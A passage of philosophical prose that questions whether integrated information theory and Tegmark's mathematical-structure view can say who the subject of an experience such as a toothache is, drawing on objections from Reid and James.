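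But they also write that such a system exists only as its structure of causes and effects, not "as such", and that this structure exists for itself. If that structure is the subject, then the toothache and the one who has it are the same thing, which revives Reid's objection that he was not a feeling but something that feels. The structure also changes when a single neuron switches on or off, so, like James's passing thought, it might not last long enough to finish a sum. The theorist also can't easily say that the whole woman has the toothache. *How to be an integrated information theorist without losing your body* explains that, on the theory's assumptions, a system that isn't maximally integrated doesn't "truly exist", and the most integrated system in a woman is probably a part of her brain.

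Tegmark makes the bolder claim that a structure has experiences. His observer is the whole bundle, and the toothache happens along a short stretch of it, so he doesn't have to say that the toothache is its own subject. But he does have to explain why the bundle feels the pain it contains. *Reality and super-reality* (2021), which agrees with him that reality is purely mathematical, notes that some people find it hard to accept that their own self-awareness is just a mathematical structure. Someone could accept that self-awareness is a structure and still deny that the structure is self-aware.
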